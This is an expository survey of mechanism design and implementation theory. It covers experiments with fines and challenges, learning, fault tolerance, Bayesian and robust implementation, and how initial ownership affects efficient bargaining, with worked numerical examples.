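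This agrees with the theoretical result that truth-telling breaks down under arbitrarily small doubt, though the cause was a little different. In theory, buyers lie because sellers stop challenging, but these sellers still challenged at least 85% of lies, and the main change was in the buyers' expectations.

Eric Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that people who draft their own contract would talk about how to play it, and so might trust each other more than strangers in a laboratory do. Aghion and colleagues agree that this is important and leave it to future experiments.

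### Buyers who take revenge

In the Melbourne experiment, a buyer had to give up 45 to make a seller lose 75 as punishment for a justified challenge, or 60 cents per dollar of damage. The experimenters chose these numbers to discourage revenge. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, studied a setting in which revenge is cheap.

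In the experiment described in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, the seller first chooses an effort level, which makes the item worth 260 or 120 to the buyer. The buyer then reports a value between 100 and 300 in steps of 20. The fines are 250, and the test offer is 5 above the reported value.

Suppose the item is worth 260 and the buyer says 240. If the seller lets it pass, he pays 175 instead of 190. If she challenges, he is offered the item at 245, and accepting is worth 15 to him. Refusing costs her 745, because she loses the price of 245 and his fine of 250, and pays a fine of 250 herself. So a buyer who would spend a little over two cents to take a dollar from her will refuse. Estimates from an earlier version of this experiment suggest people will spend between 17 and 46 cents, which is well above this threshold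 and below the one in Melbourne.

Buyers did refuse the offer, and sellers expected them to. In 460 pairings, buyers told small lies in 54% of cases after high effort and 61% after low effort, and sellers challenged a report of 240 only 18% of the time. Subjects who could choose whether to use the mechanism mostly went without it (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening 2014, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*). Combining a fine-grained scale of values with large fines therefore works badly, because the smaller the lie, the less the buyer gives up by refusing the offer.

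One redesign lowered every price by 20. This benefits buyers who are not challenged, and honest buyers are challenged less often than liars, so honesty becomes relatively more attractive. With 52 new subjects, small lies fell to about 16% and sellers challenged 58% of the reports of 240. But buyers still refused at least three quarters of the justified challenges. Over the first five rounds the average pair jointly lost 8, whereas a pair could be sure of gaining 90 without the mechanism. Over the next five rounds the average pair gained 98, out of a possible 140. Most pairs still chose not to use the mechanism afterwards.

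Fehr and colleagues had more success when they enlisted the seller's own resentment:

1. The buyer and seller report the value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the price for that value.
2. If they disagree, the seller pays her fine at once and then decides whether to challenge the buyer.
3. If she challenges, he pays a fine and gets the test offer as before, but she pays nothing more if he refuses it.

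Under the new mechanism, a seller who faces a lying buyer has already lost her fine, so she risks less by challenging him, and she has a grievance of her own. If she is certain that he will refuse the offer, challenging a report of 240 in the old mechanism would cost her 425 and him 335, so she would have to be willing to pay $1.27 to take a dollar from him. With the same fines, the new mechanism reduces that to 52 cents. In the laboratory it produced high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. But for some degrees of vindictiveness it has an additional equilibrium in which both parties report the same false value, because contradicting the buyer costs the seller money.

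*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, by Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto, Yifei Sun and Tom Wilkening (2023), also uses simultaneous reports to deal with slight doubt about the value. Because the buyer and seller report at the same moment, the seller can't be swayed by hearing the buyer say "low". There is a second stage only if they disagree, and a further choice then shows who was right. In the experiment, the mechanism performed well both when the parties were certain of the value and when they were slightly unsure.

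### Learning over repeated play

Players who don't reason their way to an equilibrium might still find it by trial and error, depending on the mechanism. An equilibrium is unstable if a small departure from it prompts responses that push play further away. James Jordan showed in 1986 that, in the smooth mechanisms he studied for the competitive rule, no reasonable process in which players gradually adjust their messages leads back to the equilibrium in every economy.

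Laboratory groups have had similar trouble with a mechanism Mark Walker designed for sharing the cost of a public good. Its equilibrium is efficient but unstable in theory, and groups that played the mechanism repeatedly in experiments by Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang (1998) and Paul Healy (2006) did not converge to the equilibrium.

In a 1999 paper, Antonio Cabrales showed that play in Maskin's mechanism converges to the desired outcome if players switch from time to time to a best response to the others' current messages and every best response has some chance of being chosen. If the equilibrium message is strictly best for each player, play also stays there, which is why Cabrales and colleagues expected their fine to help. The assumption that any best response might be chosen is strong, because in the contest of numbers a player may have many equally good messages and has to happen to choose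 one that leads back to agreement.

Mechanisms that depend on players avoiding weakly dominated messages do worse. Cabrales and Giovanni Ponti (2000) studied one by Tomas Sjöström and found that learning can end in Nash equilibria far from the intended one. A weakly dominated message earns less than the message that dominates it only when the other players send certain messages. If they stop sending those messages before a player has given up the dominated one, the player no longer has a reason to abandon it.

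*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) looks for a mechanism to suit a simple learning rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Under this rule, a player calculates how much more they would have earned in past rounds by sending some other message each time they sent their current one. The greater this regret, the more likely the player is to switch to that message. If everyone follows the rule, the long-run frequencies of the players' messages approach the set of correlated equilibria.

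Suppose a mediator draws a combination of messages at random, with known probabilities, and privately tells each player only their own message. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player, after hearing their message, would gain by sending a different one while the others send theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' messages are drawn independently. There may be many more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria, so it could be harder to make every correlated equilibrium desirable.

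A finite mechanism can implement a choice function in correlated equilibrium exactly when the function is monotonic, given two or more players and the kind of lotteries and payments that Chen, Kunimoto and their co-authors assume in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*. In the mechanism, each player reports everybody's preferences twice. As in that paper, what players say about themselves in their first reports can be used to challenge a second report.

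1. By monotonicity, somebody's honest first report would challenge any false state that leads to the wrong outcome.
2. If that somebody is another player, the reporter pays a fine larger than anything the lie could gain.
3. The remaining danger is a false state that only the reporter's own first report would challenge. A tiny fine gives the others a reason to describe the reporter's preferences truthfully, and a large one then penalizes the reporter for contradicting them.

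In every correlated equilibrium, players reach the desired outcome and nobody pays anything. So if players follow the regret rule, the share of rounds with the wrong outcome shrinks toward zero. In simulations of trade between a buyer and a seller, players reached the desired outcome without knowing anything about each other's preferences.

The result requires much less reasoning from players than Nash equilibrium does, but they must meet the same situation many times and respond only to past regret, without trying to influence what the others will do later. They must also know what an unsent message would have earned them, and the Melbourne buyers who always lied could not learn this about telling the truth. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and players still have to pay any fines they incur before then.

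### Players who make mistakes

Some players may never learn, or may not want to. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, borrows from computer science, where engineers design networks that keep working when some processors send false signals. He assumes that up to k of the n players are faulty, and that neither the designer nor the other players know who they are or what they will do.

Players can be faulty without being confused. Eliaz's example is Israel's 2001 election for prime minister, in which many Arab citizens abstained. They preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon, but wanted to punish Barak even if that helped Sharon win. A buyer who turns down a good offer out of anger would also count as faulty.

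In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each player's action is a best response whatever any k of the others do, as long as the rest play their equilibrium actions. In a game with n players, k = 0 gives Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 each player has a dominant strategy. To implement a rule, these equilibria must produce exactly the outcomes the rule selects, and the outcome must still be one the rule selects when up to k players depart from the equilibrium.

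This calls for a stronger form of monotonicity, which Eliaz names k-monotonicity. Take a choice function and an equilibrium that gives a in state θ, and suppose the function no longer selects a in state θ′. The equilibrium must then break down in θ′, so some player must gain by deviating while k others misbehave. Call the resulting outcome b. In state θ, any one of these k + 1 players might be sound while the other k are faulty, so none of them may prefer b to a there. Ordinary monotonicity requires this only of the player who gains by deviating in θ′.

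When people divide goods, this condition is often easy to satisfy, because the designer can reward the whistle-blower with a suitable bundle and give the others very little. The version of the competitive rule that limits consumers to bundles the economy could supply is k-monotonic even for k = n − 1.

Eliaz proves that with at least three players, a designer can implement any rule that satisfies k-monotonicity and no veto power if

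k < n/2 − 1.

In other words, the faulty players plus one sound player who joins them must make up less than half of the group. The theorem allows no faulty players in a group of three or four, one in a group of five, and up to 48 in a group of a hundred. It does not cover a buyer and a seller, whose contracts have been the main setting for the experiments with fines.

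## When players have private information

In most of the mechanisms so far, the players knew or nearly knew the state. In many votes and auctions, people know what they want but can only guess what others want. The designer then can't use Ben's report to check what Ann says about herself.

Player i's type, written θ_i, is everything that i knows privately. It often describes i's own preferences, but it can also include information that matters to other people, such as a soil test of the lot. The state θ is the list of all the players' types. Each player assigns a probability to every combination of the others' types, θ_−i, and these beliefs may depend on the player's own type. A player's strategy now specifies a message for each of their possible types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player sends a message that maximizes their expected payoff, given their beliefs and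 the other players' strategies.

Incentive compatibility requires honesty to be such an equilibrium when the designer simply asks for types. Formally, a social choice function f is incentive compatible if, for every player i and all types θ_i and θ_i′,

E[u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i) | θ_i] ≥ E[u_i(f(θ_i′, θ_−i), θ_i) | θ_i].

The left side is the payoff a player of type θ_i expects from telling the truth, and the right side is the payoff they expect from posing as θ_i′. Here u_i is the player's payoff, and E averages over the other players' types according to i's beliefs. By the revelation principle, any function a designer can bring about through an equilibrium of some mechanism must meet this condition.

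Incentive compatibility excludes many rules when players have private information. With three or more fully informed players it excluded none, because the designer could ignore a lone dissenter. The consumer in the earlier example could gain under the competitive rule by misreporting their tastes. If nobody else knows those tastes, nobody can contradict the lie, so no mechanism implements the rule, even though it is monotonic. The designer can still cross-check reports in the special case where the other players' combined information always reveals each player's type.

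### Paying players to be honest

Suppose Ann values the garden 40 more than the playground, while Ben values the playground 20 more than the garden. The council wants the option with the larger total value, but if it just asks them their values, both will exaggerate.

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a payment scheme for this problem between 1961 and the early 1970s. Each player receives the total value that the others report for the chosen option, less an amount that the player's own report can't affect. That amount is usually the total value the others would have had without that player. Here the garden wins and is worth nothing to Ben, but without Ann he would have had a playground worth 20, so Ann pays 20. Ben pays nothing, because Ann gets the garden with or without him.

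Apart from the fixed amount, Ann's payoff is her true value plus the value Ben reports. The council maximizes this sum if she tells the truth, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If Ben reported 50, she could win by claiming 60, but she would pay 50 for something worth 40 to her. The argument assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to a player whatever the outcome.

The difficulty is that Ann's 20 has to leave the group, because if the council gave it to Ben, he would claim 39 instead of 20 and collect 39. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no mechanism could provide public goods efficiently, because people gain by pretending to want them less than they do. Maskin and Sjostrom note that he was formally correct even when players value money in this simple way, because the payments that make honesty a dominant strategy generally don't sum to zero.

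Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a designer can balance the budget if honesty only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium. Under their expected-externality scheme, each player receives a payment from the others equal to the value they can expect, given that player's report. What Ben owes Ann depends only on her report, so it doesn't distort his incentives.

Suppose Ann values the garden at 10 or 40 and Ben values the playground at 20 or 50, with each person's two values equally likely and independent of the other's. The garden should win only if Ann's value is 40 and Ben's is 20.

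- If Ann reports 40, Ben gets the playground only when his value is 50, so his expected value is 25. If she reports 10, he always gets it, and his expected value is 35. Ben therefore pays her 25 or 35.
- If Ben reports 20, Ann gets the garden half the time, provided her value is 40, so her expected value is 20. If he reports 50, she never gets it. Ann therefore pays him 20 or 0.

| Player and true value | Expected payoff from honesty | Expected payoff from lying |
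|---|---|---|
| Ann, 40 | 20 + 25 = 45 | 0 + 35 = 35 |
| Ann, 10 | 0 + 35 = 35 | 5 + 25 = 30 |
| Ben, 20 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| Ben, 50 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 25 + 20 = 45 |

The payoffs leave out what each player pays the other, since the payer can't change that amount. In every row, the player does best by reporting honestly, and Ann and Ben pay only each other. Without the payments, Ann would always claim 40 and Ben would always claim 50.

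Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, however. If Ann values the garden at 40 but is sure that Ben will report 50, she would rather report 10 and collect the extra 10. She does the same whenever she thinks there is less than a one-in-four chance that Ben's value is 20. So the scheme works only if the players' beliefs are close enough to the ones the council used to calculate the payments. It also doesn't guarantee that everybody gains by taking part, which matters when players already own something.

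### Shared lies that survive

Both schemes make honesty an equilibrium, but other equilibria may exist. In the first scheme, suppose Ben claims 1,000 and Ann claims 0. The playground wins and nobody pays. Ann would have to pay 1,000 to change the result, and Ben has what he wants, so neither gains by changing their claim.

Postlewaite and Schmeidler drew attention to this problem under private information in a 1986 paper. It arises even in a majority vote. Suppose three neighbours vote on whether to build a garden or a playground, and each prefers the garden with probability 80%, independently of the others. Honest voting is a dominant strategy. But everybody voting for the garden whatever they prefer is also an equilibrium, as with the unanimous votes for the library. The garden then wins even if most of the neighbours want the playground, and the probability that most of them do is about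 10%.

With complete information, the council could use Maskin's mechanism to remove this equilibrium. When preferences are private, it would have to offer something that a playground supporter, say Cara, wants when the others are lying but not when they are honest. She might be allowed to ask for "the playground if both of the others vote for the garden, and the garden otherwise". That would remove the equilibrium. But if the others are honest, the request would get her the playground 64% of the time, because that is how often both vote for the garden. An honest vote would get it only 36% of the time, when at least one of the others agrees with her. She would therefore make the request even when the others are honest, and the council would no longer get the majority's choice.

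Any other request that gets Cara the playground against two garden votes has the same flaw, so no mechanism without lotteries implements majority rule here. If each neighbour prefers the garden with probability 60%, the two figures swap, and Cara would make the request only when the others lie. A lottery also helps in the 80% case. If the council responds to her request by tossing a coin whenever both others vote for the garden, she gets the playground only 32% of the time when they are honest, less than the 36% she gets by voting for it.

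Bayesian monotonicity is the general version of this test. A deception α specifies which type each type of each player pretends to be. A function f is Bayesian monotonic if, for every deception that changes the outcome, some player i has a type θ_i and an alternative rule y, depending only on the others' types, such that

E[u_i(y(α(θ_−i)), θ_i) | θ_i] > E[u_i(f(α(θ)), θ_i) | θ_i],

while for every type θ_i′ of the same player,

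E[u_i(f(θ), θ_i′) | θ_i′] ≥ E[u_i(y(θ_−i), θ_i′) | θ_i′].

The first inequality means that some player has a reason to ask for y when everyone is lying, and the second ensures that no type of that player wants y when everyone is honest. If no such y exists, players can use the deception in any mechanism that produces f. Each type acts as the type it pretends to be would have acted, and nobody gains by deviating.

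Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, proved that in economic settings, such as dividing goods, with three or more people, a designer can implement a collection of social choice functions if and only if the collection meets three conditions.

- Incentive compatibility rules out functions under which somebody gains by lying when everyone else is honest.
- Bayesian monotonicity rules out functions for which some shared lie would survive in every mechanism.
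- Closure rules out collections that tie together choices in situations the players can always tell apart. Suppose everybody knows whether the state is 1 or 2, and the council would accept the garden in 1 and the playground in 2, or the reverse, but not the same choice in both. Each option would have to be an equilibrium outcome in each state, and then nothing would stop the neighbours from getting the garden in both.

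Serrano proves a version for a single function by adapting Maskin's mechanism, keeping the contest of numbers. Each player reports a type. If only one player dissents and also names an alternative rule, that rule applies only if none of that player's types would prefer it when the others are honest. Outside economic settings, the mechanisms can be even less practical. Maskin and Sjostrom mention an example by Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen with two outcomes and two types per player, where every working mechanism needs infinitely many messages.

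Bayesian monotonicity can be extremely restrictive. In one of Serrano's examples, four people own a dollar each and there are three possible states. Two of the people always know the state. The other two recognize the first state but can't tell the second from the third, and they disagree about which is more likely. They would like to bet on which it is, and an efficient rule would let them. But suppose everyone always behaves as if the state were the first, so that no bet takes place. A person could object only by asking for more money than the first state's division gives them, and anyone would make that request in the first state too, so the designer can't grant it. As a result, only rules that choose the same division in every state are implementable.

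The methods that help under complete information also help here. Serrano shows that if the designer accepts a small chance of a wrong outcome, incentive compatibility alone is usually enough in economic settings. The main requirement is that different types of a player have different preferences over lotteries. Maskin and Sjostrom report a similarly broad result by Palfrey and Srivastava, who assume that players avoid weakly dominated strategies. That assumption would rule out the unanimous garden vote. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design*, a 2024 thesis, argues that designers may also want players to know more about each other's types, because this can eliminate bad equilibria.

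### Not knowing what players believe

Whether the council can remove the garden equilibrium depends on whether each neighbour prefers the garden with probability 60% or 80%, and the neighbours have to believe the same figure. A council rarely knows the probability or what the neighbours believe about it. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, argue that work on Bayesian implementation has had little influence on applied mechanism design because its complicated mechanisms exploit information that no real designer would have.

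A designer who doesn't know the players' beliefs can ask for them. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a 1999 mechanism by Jaewon Choi and Taesung Kim in which each player reports their own beliefs and those of a "neighbor". It assumes that all the players know the distribution from which their types are drawn. John Duggan and Joanne Roberts let the designer start from an estimate of the distribution and tolerate small errors in it. According to Novikov, designers in the Russian school traditionally used no probabilities and judged a mechanism by its result for the worst possible values of the unknown parameters.

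Bergemann and Morris set a stricter standard than any of these. A mechanism robustly implements a function if every equilibrium gives the right outcome whatever the players believe about each other's types, about each other's beliefs, and so on. They show that this is equivalent to requiring the right outcome from all messages that survive a process of elimination. For each type, the process removes every message that could not be a best choice under any belief, then repeats using only the messages that remain.

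For honesty to be even one of the equilibria under all beliefs, a function must satisfy ex post incentive compatibility. Players who learned everybody's types would then not regret having told the truth, as long as the others had also been honest. If players care only about their own types, this means honesty must be a dominant strategy. If honesty is also strictly better than any lie, robust implementation follows, because elimination leaves only the truth. In the choice between a garden and a playground, honesty is not strictly better than every lie, since many lies don't change the result, which is why Ben's claim of 1,000 could survive.

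### When one player's information affects another's value

Matters are harder when Ann's value depends on what Ben knows. If several people have noisy impressions of how good a park would be, each of them would revise their own estimate after hearing the others'. In Bergemann and Morris's example, n players choose the size of a public good, and each player's type is a number between 0 and 1. Player i values each unit at

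θ_i + γ × (the sum of the others' types),

where γ measures how much the others' information matters. A version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments satisfies strict ex post incentive compatibility for every γ ≥ 0, so honesty is always an equilibrium. Whether it is the only one depends on γ.

With these payments, a player's best report is their true type plus γ times the total amount by which they expect the others to understate theirs. Suppose there are three players and γ is 0.3. If Ann expects Ben and Cara to understate by 0.5 in total, she overstates by 0.15 to make up for it. They can't misreport by more than 2 in total, so she never misreports by more than 0.6. The same goes for Ben and Cara, so their total is at most 1.2 and Ann's limit falls to 0.36, then to 0.216, and so on toward zero. In general the limit shrinks by a factor of γ(n − 1) in each round, so the truth is all that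 survives if

γ < 1/(n − 1).

This allows γ to approach one half with three players but only one tenth with eleven.

Above the limit, no other mechanism does better. Suppose there are three players and γ is 1. Ann values each unit at 1.5 if her type is 1 and she is certain that the others' types are both 0.25, or if her type is 0 and she is certain that the others' are both 0.75. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so no set of messages, however elaborate, can be relied on to separate the two types. Bergemann and Morris extend this result to cases where a single number summarizes how everyone's types affect a player's preferences and every change of type can affect the outcome. Robust implementation is then possible only if players' values don't depend too strongly on each other's information, and whenever it is possible, asking players for their types is enough.

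The result therefore removes the need for complicated mechanisms, but only under restrictive conditions. When people want exactly the same thing and each hold part of the information, honesty is an equilibrium, but γ equals 1, which is always beyond the limit. Bergemann and Morris also cite a proof that even ex post incentive compatibility is generically impossible when each player's private information has several dimensions.

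The limit loosens when the designer knows something about players' beliefs. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) describes a 2017 result by Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta, in which the designer knows only a few facts, agreed on by all players, about how types arise. The designer uses these facts to adjust the payments so that each player's best report depends less on the others' lies, and honesty can become the only outcome that survives.

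In Makihara's model, a principal wants to give a good, such as a promotion, to the person who would make the most of it. Everyone benefits somewhat from a better choice, and people know their own valuation and those of their neighbours in a network. Without using payments, the principal can design a mechanism that picks the right person in every equilibrium, whatever people believe, if and only if at least two people are connected to everyone else.

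Suppose somebody thinks the best candidate is a person they can't observe. They are content to send any message that gets that person chosen, even a false one, so lies can remain in equilibrium. The principal can prevent this if two people observe everyone, including each other. When their reports conflict, the principal withholds just enough of the good that the weaker candidate of the two concedes. One person who observes everyone is enough if players avoid weakly dominated strategies.

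The result relies on everyone agreeing about who should get the good, apart from wanting it themselves. If the principal instead maximizes total welfare and some people benefit more than others from the recipient's success, the players may disagree. A robust mechanism then exists only if everyone is connected to everyone else.

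## Initial ownership and efficient trade

Some players may do worse under the expected-externality scheme than if they had stayed away. A council with the power to impose a decision can still use the scheme. But when people trade things they already own, anyone can refuse and keep what they have. The rules must then satisfy a participation constraint, under which no player does worse by taking part than by keeping what they start with. This constraint depends on who owns what, so a designer can sometimes make an outcome implementable by changing ownership before play.

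### Choosing a division by moving goods

The classic case is the second welfare theorem, under which any Pareto-optimal division of goods can arise as a competitive equilibrium if the designer first redistributes the same total endowment among consumers. The designer changes only who owns what at the start, and the market serves as the mechanism. The main assumptions are that consumers take prices as given, care only about their own goods, and like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one.

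In the earlier example, the first consumer starts with 3 units of the first good and 9 of the second, the second consumer starts with 9 and 3, and each values a bundle at the product of its quantities. Trade leaves both with 6 units of each good. If the designer wants the first consumer to end up with 8 of each good and the second with 4 of each, the designer can do this by moving 4 units of the first good from the second consumer to the first before they trade. The first consumer then starts with 7 and 9, and the second with 5 and 3. The goods still trade one for one, so the first consumer can afford 16 units in total and buys 8 of each, while the second can afford 8 and buys 4 of each.

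Any other transfer that gives each person an endowment of the same value at the final prices would also work. But the designer has to know those prices, and they depend on tastes. If the second consumer values a bundle at the square of the first quantity times the second, the same transfer leaves the first consumer with about 7.1 and 8.9 units of the two goods and the second with about 4.9 and 3.1. This division is also Pareto optimal, but it isn't the one the designer wanted. So a designer who only wants efficiency can leave endowments alone, while one who wants a particular division has to know a great deal about preferences. With complete knowledge, the designer could directly give the first consumer 8 units of each good and the second 4 of each.

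The transfers must also depend on things that people can't change or hide. And two consumers on their own are unlikely to take prices as given.

### The claim that ownership doesn't matter

According to a well-known argument, initial ownership does not affect efficiency, even in small groups. Suppose a workshop is worth 0.7 to Ann and 0.4 to Ben, and both know this. Ann keeps the workshop if she owns it, and if Ben owns it, he sells it to her for a price between 0.4 and 0.7. Ann ends up with the workshop in both cases, and initial ownership affects only how wealth is divided between them.

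Economists call this the Coase theorem, after a 1960 article by Ronald Coase. It assumes clear property rights and costless bargaining, and the second assumption often fails. *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships* (Loertscher and Wasser, 2019) cites a study of land in Georgia by Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie. Parcel size at the start of settlement predicted farm size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and the effect took 150 years to disappear.

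Land changes hands slowly for many reasons, including legal costs, so we can't tell from the delay alone how much any one of them matters. Private information is the obstacle we can measure with mechanism design. If Ben doesn't know what the workshop is worth to Ann, he may hold out for a price she won't pay.

### One workshop, two owners

Suppose Ann values the whole workshop at a and Ben values it at b. Each knows only their own value, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Ann owns a share r and Ben owns 1 − r, and a share is worth that fraction of its owner's value for the whole. Efficiency requires the workshop to go to whoever values it more.

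A designer can use Groves payments, which give each player the value the other reports for the outcome. If Ann's value a is higher than Ben's value b, Ann gets the workshop and Ben receives a. If b is higher, Ben gets the workshop and Ann receives b. Either way, each ends up with the larger of the two values, and honesty is a dominant strategy. The designer then charges each player a fixed fee for taking part to try to cover the payments.

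1. With probability a, Ben's value is below Ann's and she ends up with a. Otherwise she receives his value, which averages (1 + a)/2. Her expected payoff before the fee is therefore a² + (1 − a)(1 + a)/2 = (1 + a²)/2.
2. If she refuses to take part, she keeps a share worth ra. Her gain from taking part is (1 + a²)/2 − ra. This is smallest when a = r, where it equals (1 − r²)/2. A higher fee would drive Ann away when her value is r, so this is the most the designer can charge.
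3. By the same reasoning, the most the designer can charge Ben is (1 − (1 − r)²)/2.
4. The designer always pays out the larger of the two values, which averages 2/3.

The fees cover the payments exactly when

(1 − r²)/2 + (1 − (1 − r)²)/2 ≥ 2/3, which simplifies to r² + (1 − r)² ≤ 2/3.

This holds when r is between about 0.21 and 0.79.

| Ann's share | Highest fee for Ann | Highest fee for Ben | Left over after paying out 0.667 |
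|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.083 |
| 70% | 0.255 | 0.455 | 0.043 |
| 79% | 0.189 | 0.478 | about 0 |
| 90% | 0.095 | 0.495 | −0.077 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.500 | −0.167 |

No other mechanism can do better. Suppose Ann's value rises slightly. She could keep reporting the old value and gain the increase whenever she gets the workshop, so in any mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium, her expected payoff must rise at a rate equal to her chance of getting it. Efficiency determines that chance for every value she might have. All efficient mechanisms therefore give her the same expected payoff as the Groves payments, apart from an amount that doesn't depend on her value.

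The fees cover the payments only on average, but the players don't need a designer to cover any shortfall. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) construct a bidding game that achieves efficiency whenever any mechanism can. With two partners, the higher bidder takes the whole workshop, and each pays their own bid to the other, win or lose. In equilibrium, each bids half the square of their value. Someone with value v who bids as if it were x wins with probability x and pays x²/2, and vx − x²/2 is largest at x = v. Bids therefore rise with value, so the partner with the higher value wins.

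This game treats both partners alike, so the partner with the larger share needs compensation in advance. If Ann owns 70%, Ben pays her 0.1 before the bidding. In general, he pays her (2r − 1)/4, where r is her share.

The partner who is hardest to satisfy is the one whose value equals their share. If Ann owns 70% and her value is 0.7, she has a 70% chance of getting the workshop, so on average she neither buys nor sells. If her value is higher, she expects to buy and would like to understate it, and if it is lower, she expects to sell and would like to exaggerate it. Incentive compatibility requires the mechanism to leave her some gain in both cases. Shared ownership helps because a partner who might either buy or sell has less to gain by lying in one direction than a sole owner, who can only sell and so always has a reason to exaggerate.

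### When one person owns everything

At r = 1 the fees fall short by 1/6. The shortfall is an instance of a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). If a buyer and a seller have independent private values, the ranges of possible values overlap, and any value within each range is possible, then no efficient mechanism can satisfy both participation constraints without outside money. By the revelation principle, the theorem covers every bargaining procedure, however many rounds it lasts.

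The expected deficit of 1/6 equals the entire expected gain from trade, because the Groves payments give the full gain to both the buyer and the seller. The designer can't recover any of the deficit through fees, since a seller with value 1 and a buyer with value 0 never trade and so would not pay to take part.

Without a subsidy, the rule with the highest expected gains is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Expected gains then fall from 1/6 to 9/64, a loss of about 16%. The rule prevents 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

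Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game that achieves this. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller with value 0.5 asks for 0.58 and a buyer with value 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though the buyer values the object more. The game is only a partial implementation because it also has worse equilibria. In one of them, the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always offers 0, so they never trade, and neither can gain by changing their price alone.

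Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a broker who controls all trade between the buyer and the seller and wants to maximize profit. The broker lets them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, so even fewer worthwhile trades take place.

The theorem's conclusion can fail when only a few values are possible. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then leads to trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that full efficiency becomes impossible again if every value in between can occur, however unlikely. But if those values are unlikely enough, the fixed price will rarely go wrong, so the loss can be small even though full efficiency is impossible.

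A more serious assumption is that a unit of money is always worth the same to a player. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth has a large enough effect on how they value the good.

### Which starting points work

The workshop example generalizes to any number of partners and any distribution of values, as long as the partners' values are independent and come from the same distribution. Cramton and colleagues prove that equal shares always allow efficient trade without a subsidy and that sole ownership never does. Whether other splits work depends largely on the distribution. With uniform values, 58% of possible ownership splits work for two partners, 93% for four and 99% for six.

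This is an argument against allocating things by lottery, even if the winner may resell them. The US Federal Communications Commission had proposed a lottery among applicants for cellular telephone licences. The winner would be a sole owner, so no resale procedure could be fully efficient. If the applicants formed a partnership before the draw, each would in effect own an equal share, and they could use the bidding game to decide who gets the licence.

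Many two-person partnerships have a clause under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. This procedure isn't efficient either. Suppose Ann and Ben each own half of a workshop and Ann's value is 0.8. Her best price values the whole workshop at 0.65. Ben sells at that price 65% of the time, and Ann then pays less for his half than it is worth to her. But if Ben's value is 0.7, he buys her out although she values the workshop more.

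The side payments in the bidding game depend on the distribution of values, which a designer may not know. If the partners own equal shares, an ordinary sealed-bid auction works for any distribution, with the winner paying each of the others an equal fraction of the price. This auction ignores who owned what, so large owners may refuse to take part. With two partners and uniform values, both are willing to take part only if neither owns more than 57.7%.

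Equal shares are a natural starting point when nobody knows who is likely to value the asset most. Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, cover the general case, in which people's values can have different distributions. They start from a random allocation with the same distribution as the one the mechanism will produce. If Ann's value is higher than Ben's 70% of the time, she should start with a 70% chance of owning the workshop, or with a 70% share, which is worth the same to her.

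To see why this works, suppose the payments are set so that each player pays zero on average. Ann could ignore her true value and report one drawn at random from her distribution. If Ben is honest, she would then get the workshop 70% of the time and pay nothing on average, exactly as if she had stayed out. Honesty is at least as good for her as this random lie, so taking part is at least as good as staying out. Other starting points may work too. In the uniform example, any share between 21% and 79% does.

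In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, Segal and Whinston define an efficient opt-out type as a type who can stay away without any loss of efficiency, whatever the others' types are. The seller with value 1 and the buyer with value 0 are examples. Efficient bargaining is impossible if every player has such a type, ownership is simple (so that one player's staying away doesn't affect the others), and there is sometimes more than one way to share the gains. The same test applies to markets with several buyers and sellers, and to a park that can exclude anyone who doesn't pay.

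With part ownership, Ann has no efficient opt-out type, because whatever her value, she should sometimes buy or sell. The absence of such a type does not guarantee efficiency. If she owns 90% of the workshop, neither partner has one, but the fees still fall short of what efficient trade requires.

Pollution rights can also be one-sided or shared. In a town with a factory, only the firm may know its profits, and only the residents may know how much pollution bothers them. If the firm has the right to pollute, residents have to pay it to stop, so they understate their dislike of pollution. If each resident has the right to clean air, the firm has to pay them, so they exaggerate it. Both problems get worse as the town grows. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, studies an intermediate right, under which the firm may produce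 up to some level and needs everyone's agreement to go further. In some environments, any level within an interval permits efficient bargaining, so a legislator doesn't have to find an exact one. In others no level does, and an arbitrator has to force some people to accept a small loss.

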